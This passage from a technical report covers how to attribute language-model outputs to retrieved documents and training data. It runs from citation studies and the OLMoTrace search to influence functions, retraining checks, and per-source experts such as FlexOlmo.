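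The components they found affect whether the model cites. Increasing the outputs of components that promote citations by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Reducing the outputs of components that citing requires to 60% of their original values removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. These adjustments can change how often a model cites, but they do not make its answers depend on the documents.

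### Citations in medical answers

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) had 18 medical experts assess answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. The experts made 80,482 judgments. They used lists of facts that a good answer must contain, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of those facts.

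| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant retrieved passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |

In a sample of the references that matched no retrieved passage, the researchers could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant passage and 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant one. The difference was larger for Llama, whose statements were factual 85.3% of the time with an irrelevant passage and 94.0% with a relevant one. Many of the factual statements GPT-4o made while citing irrelevant passages probably came from its weights. However, a passage could lack all the essential facts and still support a minor statement that cites it, so the figures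 don't measure how often a citation was unsupported.

Retrieval also affected what the models left out. When the passages lacked an essential fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same facts when it answered without retrieval. The passages apparently led it to omit facts it would otherwise have included. Checking citations would not reveal this reliance, because an omitted fact has no citation.

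## Tracing an output to training examples

A tester can check whether a retrieved page affected an answer by deleting the page and running the model again. Doing the same for a page in the training data requires retraining the model without it, because nobody can delete a page from trained weights, and retraining is usually too expensive. Someone who has the training data can instead search it for the words of the answer, or use gradients to estimate how much each passage affected the answer.

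### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025. The tool highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. One of the models it covers, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from the later training stages.

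The search relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the list, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

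1. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs in the training data. It discards stretches that lie inside longer ones, cut a word in half or run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, picking at random if there are more.
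4. It merges overlapping stretches, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, with the question and the answer together as the query.

The first step needs only one lookup per position. Suppose the answer contains "capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city", which never occurs in the training data. In the alphabetical list, it would fall between "capital of Australia is a common quiz question" and "capital of Australia was Melbourne until 1927". The first neighbor shares the words "capital of Australia is". Any text that shared more would be closer in the list, so this is the longest match.

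The second step removes common phrases by multiplying the frequencies of each phrase's tokens and favoring the phrases with the lowest products. Six tokens that each make up 1% of the training text have a product of 10⁻¹², while three tokens that each occur once in 100,000 have a product of 10⁻¹⁵. The tool therefore ranks the second phrase higher, although it is half as long. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest phrases instead, the documents were less relevant.

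The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds in a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. The machine kept its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Why a match does not establish influence

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. In one of their examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool shows ten pages with the same words. The model would probably write the same sentence if its developers had left any one of those pages out of the training data. It would probably do so without all ten if many other pages state the fact. A matching page may also not support the answer. The output "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would match a page that says "Many people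 think that Sydney is the capital of Australia."

A training example can also influence an output without matching its text. A page that calls Canberra "the seat of the federal parliament" can make the model more likely to name Australia's capital correctly, even if the page and the answer have no phrase in common.

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue excerpts from encyclopedia articles on four technical subjects. They collected 4,701 six-token stretches in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of these stretches occurred in the model's training data, although one might expect matches to be most common in such high-probability text. The share was 67% for text about drugs and 25% for text about nuclear physics.

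Some of the other 59% may have matches that the search missed, because its index splits text into tokens differently than Pythia does. Also, 21% of the stretches repeated part of the prompt, so the model may have copied them from there. Even so, confident wording is a poor sign of copying from the training data. Matches can be useful leads, and about 20% of the stretches had between 1 and 49 of them, few enough for a person to read.

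### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates what retraining would do without carrying it out. Suppose a model has trained on N examples, ℓₙ(θ) is the loss on example n with parameters θ, and the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓₙ(θ)

The derivation assumes that training finds the single point θ\* where L is lowest. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give it in a form that amounts to these steps:

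1. Lower the weight of example k by ε, so that training minimizes L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ). With ε = 0 the example counts fully, and with ε = 1/N it is gone.
2. At the new minimum the slope is zero, so ∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓₖ(θ\*). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
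4. Solve for the rate at which the parameters move: dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ\*).
5. Assume that they keep moving at this rate until ε reaches 1/N:

θ₋ₖ ≈ θ\* + (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ\*)

If f measures the model's behavior, such as its loss on the answer "Canberra", the estimated effect of removing the example is

f(θ₋ₖ) − f(θ\*) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ\*) · H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ\*)

A training passage gets a large score, positive or negative, if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the answer's gradient or nearly the opposite direction. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions where the loss is flat, because the same push moves the parameters further in those directions.

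A model with one parameter shows the error in step 5. It predicts a single number θ for the data 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². Training gives the mean, θ\* = 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The estimated mean without the 6 is

3 + (1/3) × (−3) = 2

The true mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. For any ε, the exact minimum is (3 − 6ε)/(1 − ε). Halfway to removal, at ε = 1/6, the exact minimum is 2.4 and the straight-line estimate is 2.5. The gap grows to 0.5 at full removal because the total weight of the data shrinks as the 6 loses weight, so each further reduction moves the minimum more.

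With N numbers, the estimated shift is (N − 1)/N of the true shift. The estimate is a third too small for three numbers but only 0.1% too small for a thousand, so this error hardly matters for one document among billions. The error can matter when removing a large share of the data, such as a whole source.

Other assumptions cause more trouble in language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely train a network until its loss stops falling, and that the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions, which makes the formula fail. The usual fixes make H invertible but also change what the score estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend the method by proving that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even if the loss has no single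 minimum.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so methods have to replace it with something smaller. The simplest, gradient similarity, ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. A single token's gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC uses this to approximate the curvature with one small matrix for the inputs and another for the output gradients. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the full curvature matrix has 281 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC adds a correction that requires another pass through the data.

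Random projection shortens the gradients themselves by multiplying each one by a random matrix, chosen so that dot products between the short vectors stay close to the original ones. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) used a projection method called TRAK to reduce the 124 million numbers in a GPT-2 gradient to 2,048. TrackStar also shortens gradients and estimates curvature from how the entries of the short vectors vary together.

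An operator can compute the short vector for every training passage once, store it, and compare it with any later answer. A billion such vectors would take about 4 terabytes, as in a nearest-neighbor datastore. Keeping only one bit of each number instead of 16 would reduce this to 256 gigabytes, using the idea behind *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026). *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model so that most of each prediction passes through a few learned prototypes tied to groups of training examples.

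These shortcuts made it possible to use influence functions on large models. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study models with as many as 52 billion parameters. Shared words were the best predictor of a high score in their small models, while the similarities in larger ones were more abstract, according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported poor results on several tasks and suggested that earlier successes were due more to the choice of cases than to accurate estimates.

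*LoRIF* (2026) applied a gradient method to OLMo-3-7B and the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus. A language model rated the relevance of the top-ranked training example at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The result shows that searching for training examples is feasible with models of that size, but a relevant example didn't necessarily influence the output.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

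The passages TrackStar ranks highest often don't state the fact in question, yet an extra training step on them helps the model more than a step on sentences that do state it. This could mean that models learn facts partly from text that doesn't state them, or that gradient methods miss the sentences that do. Later experiments support both explanations.

Yu and colleagues show how a gradient method can overlook a sentence. They compare the usual training loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct token:

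∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

Suppose an encyclopedia article names the capital of Australia, and the trained model gives "Canberra" a probability p of 0.99. The factor 1 − p is then 0.01, so the word adds almost nothing to the article's gradient. A word that the model gives a low probability has a factor close to 1. Since training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, a small gradient at the end doesn't mean that the sentence about Canberra had little effect on the model earlier, when p was low.

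To measure the problem, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The new documents described invented functions, for instance one that always returns the same value, so only these documents could have taught the model the answers. Each function had 50 documents, and an equal number of distractors imitated the wording of the test questions. They counted how many of a function's 50 documents were among the 50 that each version of plain gradient comparison ranked highest:

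| Version | Share found |
|---|---|
| Usual loss, all tokens in a document | 1% |
| Usual loss, ten highest-scoring tokens | 30% |
| Negative log-odds, all tokens | 35% |
| Negative log-odds, ten highest-scoring tokens | 100% |

Most of the failure therefore came from how the method computed and added up its scores. Repetition made the standard methods worse. Without distractors, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document described each function, and less than 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When 50 documents state the same fact, each may have little influence by itself, but that doesn't explain why irrelevant documents rank above them.

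Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test how much a model's knowledge of a fact depends on sentences that state it. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two entities that occur together at least ten times in the data. The model got 20.5% of these facts right, or about 660. For each fact the model had learned, they removed the sentences that name both entities, as well as those that name only one, unless that entity has at least 30,000 mentions. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

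The second model failed on 261 of the facts that the first had learned but still got about 400 right. It may have learned some of those from sentences that the filter missed. The model also ranks a list of candidate answers in the test, so general associations can be enough. Still, a model apparently doesn't need a sentence that names Warsaw and Poland together to pick Warsaw as the Polish capital.

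The second model's overall accuracy was 17.3%, so it must also have got about 160 facts right that the first model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by interference between answers. For instance, with Warsaw gone from the data, the model can correctly answer "Prague" to the question about the Czech Republic. If removing sentences can produce accidental gains, some of the 261 losses may be accidental too.

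For the facts that only the first model had learned, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten by influence named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 26% of its top ten named both entities, or 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. These rates are far above chance in a pool of five million sentences, but someone looking for the source of a fact would find mostly other material.

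About 22% of K-FAC's top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These are an artifact of the method, which scales all gradients to the same length and so inflates the importance of a single name in a very short text.

The methods did better on some points of grammar. When they were used to explain why the model prefers "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences they retrieved contained the same construction. The figure was only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where BM25 reached 100%. Many of the remaining sentences were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". A high influence score can therefore identify text that helps the model indirectly, which a search for a statement of the answer would not find.

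### Comparing estimates with retraining

The standard check on an influence method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model on each, and record its loss on a test text. The method predicts these losses by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. The Spearman correlation then compares the predicted order of the subsets with the true order:

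ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (M(M² − 1))

M is the number of subsets, and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. If a method ranks four subsets correctly except that it swaps the first two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

The score depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size. In the example of predicting a mean, each estimate for removing half of a long list of numbers would be half the true shift, but the method would still score 1 because the estimates would be in the right order.

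The most accurate method so far avoids the Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through the training run itself. They build on *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which made such calculations practical for models of up to 2 billion parameters:

1. Train the model in a way that allows every intermediate state to be recovered.
2. Compute how the loss on the output in question responds to each parameter of the final model.
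3. Go back one training step, and compute how the weight of each example in that batch affected the loss through this step.
4. Carry the derivative back to the state before the step. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

This gives the exact rate of change for that run. MAGIC still assumes the rate stays constant, so it would also predict a mean of 2 after removing the 6, and its accuracy falls as a larger share of the data is removed. Each output requires its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

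Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost when there are many outputs. One pass back through training can measure a weighted combination of outputs as easily as a single output. Their method, SPELL, estimates the influence on each output from a small number of such passes. The results below are for language models:

| Method | Fine-tuned model | Data removed | Score |
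|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B | 1% | 0.97 |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | Gemma-2B | 1% | No better than guessing |
| MAGIC | 92-million-parameter model | 1% | 0.995 |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 outputs | Same | 1% | 0.55 |
| SPELL, 50 passes for 500 outputs | Same | 1% | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 50% | 0.46 |

The last row, from Vary and colleagues, isn't directly comparable with the others because they removed much more data and averaged five retrained models for each subset. The tests of MAGIC and SPELL fix the order of the data and all other sources of randomness.

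All these scores are for fine-tuning, so they don't measure how well the methods work on pretraining data, from which a model learns most of its facts. Chen and colleagues' smaller model, for example, started from a fixed checkpoint and trained on only 2,048 further examples. Testing the same methods on pretraining would require hundreds of complete training runs. Even for GPT-2, Vary and colleagues used 8,000 fine-tuning runs, though they also show how to get the usual score with between a fifth and a half as many.

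Predicting the effect of removing random subsets also differs from finding the passages behind one answer. A test closer to that second task removes the highest-ranked passages and retrains the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test, for only four texts, to support a measure that needs less compute, the effect of extra training on the top passages. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues evaluated TrackStar with a similar measure. Yu and colleagues also retrained models, on an existing set of facts, and report that switching to negative log-odds improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and plain gradient comparison by up to 4.9 times.

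### When retraining gives different answers

Two models trained on the same data can still differ, because developers start training from random parameters and shuffle the data. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital and a model retrained without a particular page names Sydney, the missing page may not be the reason.

Vary and colleagues measured how much of the variation comes from chance. They call λ the variance between retrainings on the same subset, divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. With R retrainings per subset, the correlation that a method appears to achieve is

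observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For a small image classifier trained from scratch, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.85 with one retraining and 0.96 with five. Chance therefore lowers EK-FAC's score on GPT-2 only slightly, from about 0.48 to 0.46.

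Fine-tuning starts from the same parameters each time, which may hide some of the randomness of a full training run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five 300-million-parameter models from scratch. The standard deviation of their final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. Fixing either the starting parameters or the data order therefore removed little of the variation.

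*f-INE* (2025) found that influence scores for individual examples are inconsistent across random seeds, which determine the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Broad patterns seem more stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared Pythia models trained with different seeds and found that largely the same subject areas contributed most at each stage, except in one run where training had gone wrong. A claim that scientific text helped a model is therefore safer than a claim that one particular article did.

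Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that influence should describe a distribution of training runs. Suppose nine of ten models trained with a page answer "Canberra", compared with six of ten trained without it. The page raises the chance of that answer by about 30 percentage points, even if removing it from a particular run would not have changed the answer.

The definition also covers effects other than a change in the average prediction. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely shifted it but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measures only averages would miss the second point's importance.

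Ilyas and Engstrom instead ask how one specific run would have turned out with the same starting parameters and data order. This is more relevant to someone asking about an answer from a model already in use, while the distribution across runs is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to include the page next time. Anyone making a claim about training influence should specify which of the two they mean, because the same page can have a large effect in one sense and none in the other.

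### What routing would change

Searching for matching text works the same way for any architecture, and OLMoTrace also covers OLMoE. But influence estimates depend on gradients, which routing affects. The influence studies discussed here all used models without routed experts, and published tests on mixture-of-experts models are hard to find, so the following points are inferences from how routing works.

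A token produces gradients only for the experts that processed it, so an influence calculation could skip many experts. If a method treats each expert's curvature separately, as K-FAC treats layers, an expert adds to the influence score only if it processed tokens from both the training passage and the text being traced. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, so two tokens routed independently would share 8 × 8/64 = 1 expert per layer on average, and a comparison of single tokens could skip nearly all the experts.

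Most of that saving disappears for whole passages, which usually reach most of the experts. Computing a passage's gradient should take about as much compute as in a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and less than in a dense model of the same total size. Random projection would produce vectors of the same length either way.

The curvature estimates might be less reliable. Each expert needs its own estimate, based only on the tokens it receives. The full training data would supply plenty of tokens, but researchers usually estimate curvature from a small sample, which may contain few tokens for a rarely used expert.

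Top-k selection is also discontinuous, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that in the earlier four-expert layer, which runs two experts per token, expert A has a logit of 2.0, B has 0.51 and C has 0.50, so A and B run. At full weight, B's output would add 4 to the score of "Canberra", C's would subtract 1, and A's would have no effect. With a gate weight of about 0.18, B adds about 0.74.

Suppose that training without a certain page would have lowered B's logit to 0.49. A gradient calculation treats the choice of experts as fixed and predicts that the score of "Canberra" would fall by about 0.01. But C would replace B and the score would fall by 0.92, so an influence function would miss almost the entire effect.

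A slight change in the data can also send a token to another expert at any training step, and that expert then learns from it in place of the first. Load balancing also links documents, because removing text that used one expert can make the router send other text to that expert. MAGIC requires the result of training to change smoothly with the weight of each example. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many ordinary training procedures don't meet this condition without modification. Switching between experts could make it harder to meet.

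Some of these jumps may average out, because each document affects many tokens and few of those tokens are close to a tie between experts. Across a distribution of runs, a jump in one model becomes a gradual change in how often the router selects an expert, which is another reason to define influence over many runs. Layers that assign experts by a fixed hash, like the earliest ones in DeepSeek-V4, don't have these jumps because removing a document can't change which experts they use.

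Sparse routing could reduce the computation needed for some comparisons, but there is no clear reason to expect it to make estimates more accurate. To test this, researchers could fine-tune OLMoE on a few thousand passages, retrain it on a few hundred random subsets, and compute the linear datamodeling score twice, once with the router free to change its choices and once with every choice fixed to the original run. If estimates agreed with retraining much better when the choices were fixed, changes in routing would be the main source of error.

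## Giving each data source its own expert

The influence of training data is hard to estimate because almost every document changes almost every parameter, in mixture-of-experts models as well as dense ones. A developer can avoid this by deciding before training which parameters each source may change. The developer then knows which data trained each expert and doesn't have to infer it from the finished weights. This knowledge is less useful if the same source also changed other parts of the model.

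### Early designs and their leaks

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a label for each document's source. The training text came from eight sources, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and each layer had one expert per source. During training, every token in a document went to the expert for that document's source, while the attention layers and embeddings trained on text from all eight.

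They then tested whether removing an expert imitates a model that never saw its source. For each source, they measured perplexity with the expert present, with the expert removed, and after retraining the whole model without that source:

| Text | Expert present | Expert removed | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
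| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of eight sources | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert produced 83% of the increase that retraining did, presumably because the shared layers retained some of what the model had learned from the source. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting. For news articles, removing the expert produced a larger increase than retraining without them. When experts share trained layers, comparing results with and without an expert can therefore understate or overstate the influence of its source. Retraining also replaced the missing text with public-domain books, which may account for part of the difference between removal and retraining.

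In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a complete model for each source. Each model starts as a copy of a seed model, and the system averages the models' output probabilities, giving more weight to those that predict the preceding text well. Removing a model fully removes its source's influence only if the seed model was never trained on that source. With a seed trained on all eight sources, removing the matching model raised average perplexity from 17.2 to 26.6. With a seed trained only on JavaScript code, perplexity rose from 19.2 to 32.8. In a larger version with 64 sources, new models started as averages of earlier ones, so deleting an early model would not remove its influence on later models.

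In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined separately trained models into a single mixture-of-experts model. They trained separate copies of Llama 2 on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, used each copy's feed-forward layers as experts, and averaged the attention layers. They then trained the merged model on all the sources for another 80 billion tokens so that the router could learn to combine the experts. After this training, each expert no longer corresponds to one source, because the mathematics expert, for example, has also trained on code and Wikipedia.

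### How FlexOlmo keeps the sources apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid joint training of the experts altogether. They wanted data owners to be able to contribute to a model without handing over their text, and to withdraw later. Their design, released in July 2025, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a dense model on public text. In the main experiment, it had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens of web pages.
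2. Each data owner copies the public model's feed-forward layers and places the copies beside the originals, so that every layer has two experts.
3. The owner trains the copied expert and its router row, the vector that scores the expert, on 50 billion tokens of private data. The public expert, its router row and the attention layers stay frozen.
4. The owner sends the trained expert and its router row to the developer.
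5. The developer places all the experts side by side and stacks their rows into one router.

Each data owner trains a new expert to work alongside the same frozen public expert, which makes the new expert more compatible with experts the owner has never seen. In a test with four sources, training the experts without this coordination lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The router row for source i starts as an average of document embeddings:

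rᵢ = (1/n) Σ E(d)

E(d) is the vector that a separate embedding model assigns to document d, and n is the number of sampled documents, here 1,000. Training then adjusts the row. It also uses a negative bias bᵢ, so that the new expert ranks above the public one for hidden state x only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

During its own training, an expert competes only with the public expert, but after merging it also competes with all the others. With the bias, an expert outranks the public expert only if its original score is higher by more than the size of the bias. Suppose the public expert scores 1.0 for a token, the news expert 1.4 and the Reddit expert 1.2. A bias of −0.3 on the news and Reddit experts lowers their scores to 1.1 and 0.9, so only the news expert still ranks above the public expert.

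### Results of the merged model

The full model has eight experts, one public and seven trained on simulated private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. Four experts run per token, using about 20 billion of 37 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues report scores with and without an optional step that tunes the router after merging:

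| Test | Public model | Merged, no tuning | Merged, router tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Question answering | 58.8 | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Average of all eleven groups of tests | 42.4 | 51.3 | 52.4 |

The paper's abstract puts the average improvement over the public model at 41%, but these averages imply 24%.

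Keeping the sources apart lowered the average score in the test with four sources. The merged model averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together. However, the jointly trained model used about twice as much training compute. With equal compute and half the data, it scored 46.3.

### What removing an expert measures

Write Eᵢ for the expert trained on source i. It depends on the public model and on source i, but not on any other source. If the developer merges the public model with the experts for a set of sources S, the result is a model M(S). Deleting Eᵢ gives M(S without i), which has exactly the parameters the model would have had if that owner had never taken part. The difference

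f(M(S without i)) − f(M(S))

is therefore the effect of removing source i from training, where f is some measure of the model's behavior. This is the retraining comparison from the start of the report, with a whole source as the unit, but the developer gets it by running the finished model twice.

Suppose an atlas publisher contributes an expert to a merged model. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 with that expert and 0.6 without it, then training on the publisher's collection raised the probability by 0.3. In an ordinary model, another expert may take over when one is removed, which makes the test hard to interpret. Here the effect of that takeover belongs in the result, because a model built without the atlas would have routed the token the same way.

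The comparison also avoids most of the chance variation between training runs, since every other expert stays identical. But it measures the effect of one particular atlas expert, and retraining it with a different random seed might give a different effect.

Removing one source at a time can still miss duplicates, for instance if an encyclopedia publisher's expert also supplies "Canberra". The Shapley value would divide the credit between the two publishers, but computing it exactly requires testing every combination of sources, which would normally mean training a model for each. With seven owners, an operator can test all 2⁷ = 128 combinations by running the same model with different experts present.

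Such interactions occur in practice. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, none of the seven models trained on a single private collection beat the public model's score of 68.7, but the merged model scored 70.8. A single number for each source would not fully explain that gain.

Shi and colleagues tested removal with the news expert. Scores on news writing fell, and scores on unrelated tests barely changed. They also measured how often models reproduce training text. They took the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, sampled ten continuations of each, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original:

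| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the collection | 0.1% |
| Dense model trained on the collection | 1.6% |
| Merged model with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The first row shows that a near-exact match doesn't prove that a model trained on a document, because some continuations are predictable. The comparison suggests that about one in seven of the merged model's extractions might have occurred without the mathematics data. Shi and colleagues consider these rates a likely upper bound because mathematics is the smallest private collection. However, their statistics list fewer tokens for Reddit (9.9 billion) than for mathematics (20.3 billion), so another collection could leak more. For sensitive data, they recommend training methods with formal privacy guarantees.

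### Limits of the comparison

The optional router tuning makes the comparison inexact. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and the developer uses those documents to tune all the router rows together. If the developer then deletes the news expert, the remaining rows still reflect its presence and the documents its owner selected. Tuning raised the average score by only 1.1 points and lowered the scores for mathematics and programming. An operator who needs exact attribution could skip the tuning, or repeat it after each removal without the removed owner's documents.

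When sources overlap, the comparison is still valid, but removing the news expert measures only what the news collection adds to everything else the model learned. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news from the public web text. Blog posts that summarize news articles would probably remain in the public data, as would any articles the classifier missed. For a fact as common as Australia's capital, the news collection may therefore add almost nothing, even if the fact appears in it thousands of times.

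A data source can also include material from elsewhere. The Reddit expert trained on exam-style questions and answers that GPT-4o mini generated from Reddit posts, so its effect includes whatever GPT-4o mini added. Paying Reddit users based on this effect would partly reward them for information that came from GPT-4o mini.

Deleting the public expert would leave in place most of what the model learned from the public text, because all the owners' experts started as copies of the public one and the attention layers were trained only on public text. The design can therefore measure the influence of the private collections, but not that of the public collection.

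A routing log is still a poor substitute for the comparison. Shi and colleagues found that the public expert ran often, whatever the subject. With four of eight experts active per token in each of 32 layers, nearly every expert probably runs at some point in an answer of ordinary length. Finding the news expert in the log is therefore weak evidence that the news collection mattered.

Finally, the comparison cannot distinguish one news article from another. An owner could divide a collection among several experts, but each expert in FlexOlmo adds about 4.3 billion parameters, so a separate expert for every article is infeasible. To distinguish documents within a source, the owner would have to apply the gradient methods for single examples to that source's expert.

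### Successors in 2026

*FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces the size of some experts by storing them as low-rank approximations, which describe the change to a weight matrix with two much smaller matrices. This might make it practical to divide data more finely.

*MetaMoE* (2026) argues that FlexOlmo's router row reveals the average embedding of an owner's private data, and proposes mixing in embeddings of public documents before sharing the row. This criticism applies fully only to the row's starting value, because FlexOlmo then trains it further. Even so, the trained row may still reveal much about what the owner's data is about.

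The most direct successor, *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to later stages of training. It adds separately trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished chat model. Freezing the shared parameters no longer worked. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use when the embeddings and output layer were frozen, compared with 46.4 when they could change. Reinforcement learning also required changes to attention.

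Morrison and colleagues let each expert's training change some shared parameters, then average the different versions of those parameters when they merge the experts. They train the router on examples from every domain. The merged model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on all the data.

Deleting an expert from this model would not fully remove the influence of its source, because the averaged layers and the router would still carry traces of it. To remove those too, the developer can merge the remaining experts again without that source's version of the shared layers, and train a new router without its examples. Because each expert trained independently, the result would be the same model as if the source had never been included. This takes more work than deleting an expert from FlexOlmo, but far less than retraining everything.

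When they added experts one at a time, adding the mathematics expert first raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5. Adding the safety expert last raised it from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed the other scores by no more than about two points. The mathematics data probably did not cause the first increase, because an expert fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 43.2 on safety. Mixing general instruction data into its fine-tuning raised this to 72.7. Comparing scores before and after adding an expert therefore measures the effect of everything the expert trained on, which may include more than the subject it is named after.

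*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets groups of experts form without source labels. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, and each token's experts must come from that pool. The resulting groups correspond to subjects such as mathematics and code. In a model with 14 billion parameters, keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered exam scores by about 1 point, compared with 10 points in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. However, the model trains on all the data together, so removing a group disables a subject without showing what any publisher contributed.

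### Reserving parameters during joint training

A developer can also train one model on all the data but restrict which parameters certain texts may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking selected gradients. Each prediction uses the whole model, but the chosen texts mainly update a reserved set of neurons, which the developer deletes after training.

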